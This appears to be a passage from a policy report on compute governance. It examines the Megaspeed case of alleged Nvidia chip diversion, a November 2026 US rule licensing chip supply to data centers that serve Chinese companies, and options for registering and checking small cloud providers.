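This is exactly the extra capacity that Megaspeed was due to supply to Apex. The July order, for 17,928 chips at about $44,800 each, also resembles a later shipment. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million, according to Bloomberg's reporting in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about $44,900 per chip.

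The same machines therefore probably appear three times, as a purchase in July, an import in November and capacity for Apex by the end of February. Together, the machines could finish a 10^26 run in about 65 days. But the match doesn't prove that Megaspeed delivered the capacity, and Reuters couldn't establish which deals went through, who the end users were, or whether Megaspeed obtained any US export licences it needed.

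The deposits also suggest that a customer can get around a shortage of unsold chips by paying for the hardware in advance. They come to about $3.45 million per system, slightly more than the $3.2 million Megaspeed agreed to pay for each GB300 system. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found another financial link. In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment to Apex as security for its obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026.

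Culper Research, an investment firm, went further and alleged that Alibaba may have used Apex to put billions of dollars into Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to profit if investors believed the allegation.

Megaspeed was also arranging data-center capacity. A May 2025 entry describes 96 megawatts from YTL in Malaysia for seven years, at a cost of $897 million. In August 2025, Megaspeed was considering another 100 megawatts from Computility Technology. At about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, the two sites could hold about 235,000 H100e, enough for seven 10^26 runs at once.

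#### What the parties dispute

The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping to move Nvidia chips into China. That would be more serious than renting chips to Chinese companies, which was often legal if the chips stayed outside China. The records Reuters reviewed don't show any hardware reaching China, and they don't show whether Chinese companies used Megaspeed's chips remotely. According to a summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the New York Times reported that nearly $2 billion of chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to be serving Chinese clients remotely.

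Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In The Korea Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left firm in August 2025* (2026), it called its business lawful and said that some media claims lacked "verifiable evidence". It has hired outside lawyers to investigate its compliance with US export law. Bloomberg has reported that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, who the company says left on 30 August 2025.

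Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, except for replacement parts that the Commerce Department later allowed. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place, and that the US government had told it there was no need to cut Megaspeed off. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

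Nvidia's ban evidently didn't stop Megaspeed from getting chips. The GB300 order went a month after the ban to Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the US blacklist. Nvidia told Reuters in December 2026 that it was completing its checks on Aivres and didn't plan to sell to it.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List because of the risk that they would divert chips. It will normally refuse to license exports to them. A listing isn't a criminal conviction, according to Prokerala's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). Alibaba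 called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied diverting any restricted chips, according to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026).

Singapore has its own investigation. Its authorities said that servers with advanced chips went to Malaysia and that they suspected the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to what exporters had declared.

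#### What the case means for a compute rule

Megaspeed's purchases in the table add up to about 97,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the world total. Leaving the company out of a rule would barely reduce the share of compute the rule covers. But if the regulator were concerned about Chinese developers renting restricted chips, Megaspeed could matter more than a hyperscaler with fifty times as many chips.

A fleet cutoff of 24,400 H100e would have included Megaspeed if the company received even half of those machines. But a US rule that covered only American providers wouldn't have applied to a Singapore company with its own chips in Malaysia. A regulator worried about customers moving should therefore look at new and mid-sized operators abroad, as well as very small ones at home.

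The case is weaker evidence about customer identification. Chinese companies rented abroad because US controls kept them from buying the chips, which is a much stronger reason to go elsewhere than having to show identification. Apex also didn't hide its identity very well, since its registered address is in a building leased by Alibaba and its Southeast Asian shopping business. An ordinary check of beneficial owners would probably have found Alibaba, but the operator would also have needed a duty to report it.

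### Adding up a customer's use across providers

A customer that splits its work among providers, or buys through resellers, can stay below a threshold that each seller applies separately. The main remedy is for a regulator to apply the threshold to the customer's total use. This requires a central register and two thresholds, one for reporting and a higher one for full checks.

For a 10^26 run, the higher line could be 70 million H100-hours in any 120 days, and the reporting line could be a tenth of that, or 7 million. Each operator would report any customer above 7 million to the register, with the customer's verified identity, ultimate parent company and hours used. The register would add up the reports, and if the total passed 70 million, the regulator would tell all the operators involved to carry out full checks.

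A lower reporting threshold makes splitting harder but produces more reports. If all 20 million H100e ran constantly for 120 days, they would supply 57.6 billion H100-hours, so at most about 8,200 customer accounts could pass a threshold of 7 million H100-hours. At 0.7 million, the maximum would be about 82,000. The real numbers would be far lower, because the largest customers use much more than the threshold.

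#### Matching the records

The register would have to match customers by parent company as well as by name. Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to its 2024 financial statements. If a developer rented through that many subsidiaries, a register that matched only names would list it as seven medium-sized customers.

The register would also have to avoid counting the same compute twice. Megaspeed's records include about $300 million of cloud-services agreements between its own Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. If one subsidiary reported hours as a sale within the group and the other reported the same hours as a sale to the final customer, the total would be too high. Operators should mark any compute that the customer intends to resell, and the register should count only the final user's hours.

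The register should receive reports from every operator but show none of them the totals, because the American provider is often a direct competitor of the foreign laboratory renting from it, as Fist noted. He also suggested secure hardware that can verify facts about a training run without revealing the customer's code or data.

#### Finding operators that don't report

A register leaves out hours that nobody reports, but a regulator can look for missing operators by comparing chip sales, import records and data-center power. The 249 GB300 systems, for example, would need a site with about 38 megawatts of power. If a company imports that many chips and reports no site with enough power, the regulator should ask where they are. US officials noticed this kind of gap between Megaspeed's imports and its known data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China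 govt ties accused of smuggling*.

No single set of records is enough. Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through distributors, server makers and other partners, so it may not know where they end up. Bloomberg found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed, the number was 50,000 too low. If the uncounted chips were H100s, they would be enough for a 10^26 run. Malaysian import records could have revealed the GB300 shipment, but only to someone who had access to them and knew that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

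Inspections help, but they show only what is in the building that day. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips elsewhere. A regulator could ask for regular usage records between visits, since a company that had moved its chips would have to fake the records.

For providers abroad, all of this depends on other governments. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that his country doesn't enforce US export controls, although it helps with American checks and investigates breaches of its own laws. A US regulator would need agreements with Singapore and Malaysia to get import and customer records routinely, before a company comes under criminal investigation.

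## The November 2026 US rule on renting AI chips to Chinese companies

The United States can put pressure on a data center in Malaysia without waiting for the Malaysian government, because it can deny the data center American chips. Under a rule that relies on this power and took effect on 19 November 2026, a company needs a US licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

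The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including Iran, Cuba and North Korea, but China is the main target. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. Under the rule, a customer's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's text applies this requirement to data centers "wherever located" that serve companies from embargoed countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described it as a restriction on data centers in those countries.

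### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the line works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A data center reaches the threshold by renting 758 H100s to Chinese companies. Those chips would fill about 95 servers and need roughly a megawatt of power, including cooling. Fewer chips would reach it if they were faster.

| Chip | Number needed to reach the line |
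|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | About 1,150 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 |
| Google TPUv7 | About 330 |
| Nvidia GB200 | About 300 |

Nvidia sells GB200s in systems of 72. Four systems contain 288 chips, slightly under the threshold, and a fifth would exceed it.

This is tiny by the standards of frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about ten and a half years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, and in 90 days they could do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

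| Quantity of compute | H100e | Multiple of the line |
|---|---|---|
| The November 2026 line | 758 | 1 |
| SK Telecom's Blackwell chips | About 2,500 | 3 |
| Meta's cluster for Llama 3 405B | 16,000 | 21 |
| A 10^26 run in 90 days | 32,500 | 43 |
| SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 620,000 | About 820 |

The Bureau wants to restrict computing power for both training and running advanced models. 758 H100s can run a finished model for many users, and could also fine-tune a powerful model that a Chinese developer had downloaded or trained elsewhere.

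More efficient training would make the line look less strict over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, 758 H100s could match the capability of today's 10^26 run about 20 months from now. If it falls only threefold each year, that would take almost three and a half years.

A low threshold also makes it harder to split up a large project, because the rule counts compute at each data center and doesn't add up what one customer rents from different providers. With a threshold of 32,000 H100s, a Chinese developer could rent almost enough for a 10^26 run from a single provider without anyone needing a licence. Under the actual threshold, the developer would have to combine chips from 43 data centers without fast links between them. That would make training very difficult, though serving a finished model this way would be much easier.

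### Why the rule reaches small clouds

The 12 million TPP threshold applies only to the computing power a data center provides to Chinese companies, whatever the size of its fleet. A regional cloud with 1,000 Blackwell chips could need a licence if it rented about 300 of them to a Chinese company, while this part of the rule does not affect a hyperscaler with a million chips and no Chinese customers.

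Only an operator with less than 758 H100e in total can be sure of staying under the threshold. Every provider in the earlier list that has a published count of deployed chips is larger. Even the 125 smallest providers that SemiAnalysis tracked might have averaged as much as 4,000 to 5,000 H100e. A provider of that size would reach the threshold with about a sixth of its chips.

Nscale had a Chinese customer well above the rule's limit before the rule existed. It rented more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips at a Norwegian data center to Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance (Morales 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). At about 2.3 H100e per B200, 2,000 chips would be roughly six times the limit. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, so a small cloud can depend heavily on one Chinese customer even if a rule treats the amount of compute as small.

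The rule sets its limit in TPP, which measures how fast the chips are but not how long the customer has them. On a plain reading, a data center that provides 1,000 H100s for one day (24,000 chip-hours) exceeds the limit, while one that provides 700 H100s for a year (more than 6 million chip-hours) does not. A limit on chip-hours would treat these customers more sensibly, but an exporter would find it harder to apply before the chips had arrived.

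Operators also need to know whether to add up different customers' chips. In one passage the Bureau refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies" from the restricted places. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s, none is near the threshold when counted separately, but together they have 1,000. A cautious operator would compare the combined total with the threshold.

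### How the US reaches a foreign operator

Before November, a data center could usually rent out chips to customers in places where the US wouldn't let anyone ship those chips. The Bureau said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the new rule as narrowing that position without fully overturning it.

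The November rule gets around the old opinions by regulating the supply of the chip. It requires a licence to export, re-export (from one foreign country to another) or transfer (within a foreign country) a chip for the restricted use. US controls continue to apply to a chip after its first sale, so they can cover a Malaysian operator that has never signed a contract with an American company.

That approach may leave a gap inside the United States. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Texas data center, the chips never leave the country, so there may be no export to license. The rule mainly concerns overseas data centers, and Congress has considered separate legislation on renting.

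The requirement covers chips and the servers built around them, but not memory chips sold separately. A supplier can't avoid it by putting an American chip in a foreign-made server. Normally a foreign product can be exempt from US export rules if a small enough share of it is American, but Morrison Foerster notes that a supplier can't use this exemption when it knows about a prohibited use.

#### What the supplier has to know

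The licence requirement depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. Refusing to ask obvious questions is a poor defence, as it was under the 2024 proposal. The required investigation of customers must cover any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

That investigation covers more companies than the licence requirement does. If a Chinese investor owned 20% of a French AI company, the operator would need to look into the connection, but the company would still have its headquarters in France, so the operator might not need a licence.

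Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing suggest how much checking a supplier might have to do. Morales reports that the filings did not mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer. A chip exporter that read them would have to find out who owned Spring. That is reasonable to expect for a customer responsible for most of a company's revenue, but it would be much harder for hundreds of small accounts, some of which might belong to resellers.

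The phrase "direct or indirect access" means that a Chinese developer's use can count even when it rents the chips through a reseller. For example, a Malaysian data center might rent chips to a Singapore reseller that serves a Chinese developer. The data center would have to learn about the developer from the reseller.

#### Adding up linked data centers

The rule counts "linked data centers" together because an operator might try to stay below the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

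An operator might have three sites that each provide 400 H100s to Chinese companies. If the sites are linked, the total of 1,200 exceeds the threshold, but if they are separate, each site is well below it.

This could greatly affect the biggest clouds, because they usually connect their data centers so that customers can move work between them. A hyperscaler could exceed the limit even if no building had more than a few dozen chips serving Chinese customers, but an operator of three small, unconnected sites could supply more chips in total without needing a licence.

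Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Separation might make compliance easier, but an operator could also use it to keep each site under the limit. Whether the aggregation rule prevents much splitting will probably depend on how much separation is enough for sites to be counted separately.

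#### When an operator changes customers

A data center may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive but gain some later. Suppose a Japanese cloud company buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers, then decides to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The exporter had no reason to ask for a licence, but whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the data-center operator or another party, now needs one.

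This part of the rule makes the operator responsible at the point when it has the best information. It also brings the Bureau closer to regulating the rental itself, since the customer may change while the chips stay in the same rack. A company using the 2009 opinion to challenge the rule would probably challenge this part first.

Operators that already provided more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. If they miss the deadline, they "face future export restrictions".

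A fast-growing neocloud would have a strong reason to comply, because losing future chips could be disastrous for it. An operator that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose, at least until it needs spare parts or replacements. The threat is also weaker against a company set up for one project, because its owners can close it when the contract ends.

The Bureau also plans to pressure governments. It will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules. It can also blacklist individual foreign companies. These threats could persuade a government that wouldn't otherwise enforce US law to share records, but they could turn a dispute over one data center into a trade dispute.

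### Recommendation systems and five additional countries

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops use to suggest products and social media companies use to choose posts. The Bureau's reason is that these systems don't pose the same national security threat as advanced general-purpose models.

The exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos. Nscale might not need a licence if ByteDance's subsidiary used the Norwegian chips only for that, but it probably would if the subsidiary trained a large language model on them.

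An operator may struggle to tell the difference, because both jobs can use the same servers and the customer can switch from one to the other without moving any hardware. Egan and Heim suggest looking at network traffic, which could help distinguish a large training run from a system that answers users but might not distinguish a recommender from a chatbot. The operator would then have to rely on the customer's word, perhaps backed by a contract that bans other uses. The exception makes sense as policy, but a dishonest customer could easily lie to qualify for it.

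Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them, because the Bureau thinks the risk of diversion is unusually high there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States does not need this licence if the supplier meets certain reporting conditions. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for a Malaysian data center without the licence, while a Malaysian company buying the same chips for the same local customers would need it. Microsoft would still have to comply with the separate limit on serving Chinese companies.

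The table shows how the two requirements apply to some simple cases. It assumes that the supplier knows the intended use.

| Case | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian cloud company buys 500 H100s for local customers | Yes, because of the country |
| Microsoft sends 500 H100s to its own Malaysian data center for local customers | No, if the supplier reports as required |
| A Norwegian data center buys 2,000 B200s to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
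| The Norwegian data center rents them to a Chinese company only for recommending videos | Probably not, because of the exception |
| A French cloud company buys 500 H100s to rent to a Chinese company | No, unless linked sites bring the total over the line |
| A Japanese cloud company reassigns 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because the use has changed |

The 12 million TPP line may matter less to a Malaysian or Singaporean neocloud than the other half of the rule, which requires it to get permission for even a modest shipment. Its American competitors don't need that permission. Their advantage could push more customers toward hyperscalers, where US officials have better access to records, but it could also make the five governments less willing to help with enforcement.

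The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company that can't rent Nvidia chips to design its own and have a foreign factory make them. Chip factories already have to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some ways of showing this when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which exporting AI chips requires a licence.

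### What led to the rule

#### The January rule and the House bill

Two attempts to deal with remote access came within days of each other in January 2026. On 12 January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler had introduced in 2025. The act would let the Commerce Department regulate foreign access to controlled technology through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

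The Act would be more direct than the November rule because the Department could regulate renting itself, without having to find an export or a change in how a foreign company used its chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as covering some foreign access to computing power in the United States, the area where the November rule seems weakest.

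In *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026), the law firm Crowell told companies to expect more customer verification and more detailed records of individual transactions if the bill became law. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519. When the November rule came out, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the House had passed the bill and that senators were considering other measures, including one to track AI chips.

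The January rule on selling chips to China came three days after the House vote. It allowed case-by-case review of licence applications for chips such as the H200, but set many conditions. The exporter had to show that American customers could still get enough of the product, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test it. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that shipments to China and Macau couldn't exceed 50% of what US customers received.

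Those conditions included the recipient's customer checks and the list of remote users from restricted places. They were useful for chips going to China itself, but did much less about chips exported to a data center in Malaysia, where a Chinese company might rent them later.

The January rule in the Federal Register also kept a presumption that the Bureau would refuse exports to Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of receiving an H200 in China than at its own data center in Singapore. The November rule provides for case-by-case review of data centers that want to rent chips to Chinese companies, so the Bureau might treat those data centers more leniently than the Chinese companies themselves.

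#### The May guidance

By May 2026 exporters were unsure which restrictions still applied, because the Department had stopped enforcing the January 2025 export framework without removing it from the regulations. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that addressed part of this uncertainty, stating that exporters still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies, wherever the chips were going.

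This requirement was older than the 2025 framework, so the decision not to enforce the framework didn't affect it. Crowell's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that exporters could ignore the framework's country restrictions only when no such company was involved.

Until further notice, the guidance let genuine data center operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, provided they otherwise followed the export rules. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026) suggests that the Bureau's reference to voluntary self-disclosure, the process by which a company reports its own violations, may have been a warning that it expected exporters to check their old transactions.

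The Bureau had made clear that a Chinese company couldn't avoid the licence requirement by receiving chips in another country. But it had not clearly answered the main question about renting: what happened when a non-Chinese company owned the chips and only rented them to a Chinese one.

#### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

Nvidia's quota for its overseas cloud partners, which Downing puts at 51% non-Chinese business, is a far looser limit than the government's for any sizeable provider. If it applies to capacity, the 49,000 H100e that a partner with 100,000 could rent to Chinese companies is about 65 times the November line. The two limits are equal only for a partner with about 1,550 H100e, since

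758 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 1,550

Above that size, the US line is stricter. Below it, Nvidia's limit is.

The quota might apply to revenue instead. Nscale got 73% of its 2025 revenue from ByteDance's subsidiary, which would have put it far over the limit if the quota had applied that year. A partner could easily lower the Chinese share of its revenue by signing a large contract with Microsoft or Anthropic, even if its Chinese customer kept every chip.

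Still, Nvidia's quota and the government's rule can each put pressure on a cloud company only if it needs more chips. Nvidia can respond faster than a licensing office, but it wants to keep selling chips. The Megaspeed case also shows that a determined buyer can turn to another supplier.

#### An unusual author

By June, supporters of tougher national security controls were arguing that the Bureau had no authority to require a licence for cloud access. One of them, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), therefore argued for legislation that would add remote access to the 2018 Export Control Reform Act. In November the administration used its existing powers over chips instead of waiting for Congress.

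BIS issued the rule but announced that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

The arrangement followed a public disagreement over Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. ABC News reports that President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid damaging relations with China.

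### Objections and defences

The basic argument for the rule is that stopping a Chinese company from buying 10,000 chips abroad makes little sense if it can rent the same 10,000. BIS presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology had already called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't buy chips.

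This argument is strongest for large, long-term rentals, because a Chinese developer that reserves an entire data center for three years gets much of the benefit of owning it. The argument is weaker for a company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend, but the rule can apply to both. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up data centers among the main issues companies should consider commenting on.

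The rule will be hard to enforce because a licence requirement doesn't by itself show officials who is renting what. The Bureau can find a large shipment in trade records, but those records don't show that a cloud company later rented 800 chips to a Chinese customer. The Bureau will depend on operators to investigate their customers, and on suppliers or rivals to report operators that don't.

The Megaspeed investigation suggests how long this can take. The Commerce Department requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and made on-site checks with Singapore police the following month, but it didn't blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026. A provider slightly over the 758-chip line would probably attract much less attention than one of Megaspeed's size.

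Trump's explanation for the delay suggests that officials may hold back for diplomatic reasons, a problem that more inspectors won't fix. The promised case-by-case licensing would also let the administration be strict or generous as relations with China change, without rewriting the rule.

Companies also object to how the Bureau describes earlier data-center deployments. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's assertions "contestable", particularly where Chinese companies had remote access. The disagreement could be expensive for a company that bought chips for a Chinese tenant if it relied on the Bureau's view that renting computing power wasn't an export. If the Bureau now considers those chips to have been "for" a Chinese company all along, the original shipment could have needed a licence under the older requirement.

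The two positions can be reconciled, because an opinion about cloud services doesn't necessarily settle whether shipping the hardware required a licence. But an operator could reasonably have missed that distinction, especially after the May guidance allowed existing data centers to keep running. Punishing companies for these earlier deals could also discourage them from disclosing which chips Chinese customers are using now.

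The last complaint is about timing. The Commerce Department used its powers under the 2018 Act to put the rule into force without first asking for comments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but operators with existing Chinese customers must obtain their licences by 17 February. If the Bureau agreed to raise the limit or change how it counts linked sites, it would have only 29 days after comments close to do so before the licence deadline. A small cloud company may have to apply for a licence, or drop a customer, under a limit that the Bureau later changes.

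## Setting lighter duties for small providers

A small cloud company has to pay for compliance out of far less revenue than Microsoft does. Much of the cost is the same whether the company has 50 customers or 50,000, because someone still has to write the procedures, build the software that collects customers' details and get legal advice. A regulator that wants to reach small operators therefore needs to know what each duty costs them, and whether a cheaper one would work as well.

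### What the US government expected compliance to cost

The most detailed official figures come from the 2024 US proposal on customer identification. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives totals of about $271,000 a year for 25 companies and $171.7 million for 1,837, which works out to about $10,800 and $93,500 per company.

Checking new customers and updating the company's program account for about $144 million of the $171.7 million high estimate. The Bureau assumed an employee would take 20 minutes to check a customer, which costs about $39 at the wages it used. A company with 1,000 new customers a year would spend about 330 hours and $39,000 on these checks. It would spend about the same on updating its program if changes in its business or in the threats it faced required three updates a year.

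The Bureau also estimated that an average company would need 274 hours, or about seven weeks of one person's time, to learn the rule, write a program and carry it out for the first time. That time would cost about $32,000 at the same hourly rate. Updating the program and certifying it to the government would then take about 91 hours a year.

### Why small providers objected

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized cloud, web-hosting and data-center companies, argued that these figures were far too low. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up an identification program. Many companies collect only billing information at sign-up. They would have to redesign their sign-up pages to verify identity documents, then store the information securely for years.

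This estimate comes from one unnamed member of a group that wanted the government to withdraw the proposal, so it is probably closer to a worst case than to an average. But it shows why a duty that is trivial for one operator can be serious for another. The table assumes each operator rents out all its chips all year at $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan used.

| H100s rented out | Yearly revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue |
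|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4.4 million | 23% |
| 1,000 | $44 million | 2.3% |
| 32,500 | $1.4 billion | 0.07% |

The Coalition also called the government's low estimate of 25 affected companies implausible. It pointed to a better-matching industry category, covering computing infrastructure and web hosting, with more than 17,000 businesses. The criticism is fair, since the proposal covered proxy services and content delivery networks. It matters much less for a rule limited to AI chips, because SemiAnalysis found only 209 providers to track.

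The Coalition challenged the $39 estimate by citing a 2022 survey in which global banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Banks may investigate more deeply than a cloud company would need to, but 20 minutes seems short for finding out who owns a foreign company. Even so, the number of customers matters more than the price of each check. A GPU cloud that checked ten large customers at $4,500 each would spend $45,000, while a web host that checked 100,000 customers at $39 each would spend $3.9 million.

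After comments on an earlier version in 2021, the Bureau had agreed to let providers fit their programs to their size and risks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that this was of little use without a clear standard. The proposal didn't explain how much checking would be enough for a low-risk service, and a violation could bring a fine of up to $250,000. A cautious company would therefore check every customer, including Americans, because it can't treat a customer as American until it has checked.

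The law firm Steptoe read the text similarly. It thought officials could reject a program that met every specific requirement if they decided it didn't address the company's risks, and that providers might in practice have to apply most of the checks to all their customers. Steptoe and the Coalition both doubted that the exemption for companies with good abuse-detection systems would save much work, because a company would need an extensive system to qualify.

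The complaint about unclear standards seems justified, and a regulator could fix the problem with a safe harbor, a published list of steps that protects a company from penalties if it follows them. The Coalition asked for one, and also wanted the government to publish criteria for judging a service's risk, including how much computing power it provides.

The Coalition's more basic objection was that identity checks don't stop attackers. It quoted a presidential advisory committee, which concluded in 2023 that such checks would be "unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. Hackers can use stolen identities or move to a provider abroad. This argument is stronger for someone who needs one cheap server for an afternoon than for a developer who needs 32,500 chips for three months. To pass the checks, that developer would need a convincing shell company, not just a stolen name and credit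 card.

### Ways to reach small operators without full duties

#### Registration

The lightest duty is for an operator to tell the regulator that it exists. On a short form, it could list its owners, its sites, the number of AI chips it runs and the size of its largest customer. The annual certification in the 2024 proposal would have served partly as a register. According to Steptoe, providers would have described their services, listed their foreign resellers and reported how many employees and customers they had. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected this to take 8 to 24 hours of a manager's time, worth roughly $900 to $2,800, including a review of the past year's compliance. A simple registration form should take less time.

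A register would give the regulator a proper count of small operators and show when one was approaching a size cutoff. But an annual form is too slow for an industry in which CoreWeave doubled its fleet in nine months. Operators should also have to update their entry whenever their fleet grows by, for example, half.

The register wouldn't show who most of the customers were. The operators a regulator most wants to find are also the least likely to register, so even a light duty needs a penalty. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

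#### Duties that begin with a large customer

A rule can leave a small operator alone until it takes on a large customer, as Egan and Heim proposed. Under the reporting threshold suggested earlier, 7 million H100-hours in 120 days, a customer would have to keep this many chips running the whole time:

7,000,000 ÷ (120 × 24) ≈ 2,430 H100s

An operator with fewer chips than that could never have a customer to report, and one with 5,000 could have at most two at once. Small clouds would only have to watch their billing totals, but a large customer would face the same check at any provider.

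This trigger also answers one of the Coalition's better objections. The Coalition argued that providers couldn't report foreign customers' AI training, as the 2024 proposal required, because they can't see what their customers run. It wanted providers to be allowed to rely on the customer's own statement. Under a threshold based on use, a provider needs to know only how many chip-hours it has sold.

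The main weakness of lighter duties is that a developer could split a large order, for example by renting 2,000 chips from each of several small clouds. Some bank customers did much the same after the US required banks to report transactions above $10,000. They broke up larger sums across different accounts or days, a practice known as structuring, which is now a crime.

Cloud providers could find some of these customers by comparing records, but Egan and Heim warned that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. They wanted the government to publish guidance on what companies could share. The central register described earlier would avoid most of this problem.

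#### Borrowed identity checks

A small provider could also leave identity checks to a company that already does them. The 2024 proposal let American resellers adopt their supplier's program. A regulator could extend this option to small operators that own their chips, letting them use a larger cloud company or a specialist identity firm. The operators would still have to connect the service to their sign-up pages, but they wouldn't have to design a program or train a team to run it.

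If fifty small clouds used the same service, it would apply one standard to shell companies and could give each customer a single identifier. But a developer that fooled the service once could then rent from all fifty clouds. The advisory committee quoted by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected identity checks to increase demand for fraudulent accounts, and a widely accepted account would be especially valuable.

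An independent service would probably attract more small clouds than one run by a competitor. The regulator also has to decide who is liable for mistakes. A small provider that remains fully liable may repeat the service's checks, in which case the service saves it no work. A safe harbor could protect providers that used an approved service and kept its records, unless they ignored an obvious warning.

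#### Contract terms for resellers

A regulator can reach foreign resellers through their contracts with domestic providers, as the 2024 proposal would have done. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that about half of US providers had at least one foreign reseller. It expected each of these providers to need about three weeks of a manager's time and ten hours of a lawyer's to explain the rules to its resellers.

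Steptoe explains that if a reseller failed to report a large training run and didn't fix the problem, the supplier would have to suspend service until it received adequate assurances.

Contract terms can reach companies that would never appear on a domestic register, but only if those companies depend on someone else's computing service. No cloud company could have cut off Megaspeed, for example, because Megaspeed had its own chips. Suppliers also lose revenue when they drop a reseller, which gives them a reason not to investigate closely.

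The regulator could check some resellers itself, perhaps by trying to rent chips under an invented company's name. It should also make sure that each contract requires resellers to impose the same terms on any reseller that buys from them.

#### Chip suppliers' sales records

Only a few companies design most of the world's AI chips, so a regulator can learn about small operators from their suppliers. For each sale, the supplier could record the buyer, its parent company, the delivery address, and the number and model of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule already does part of this by requiring chip exporters to investigate their customers and report some shipments.

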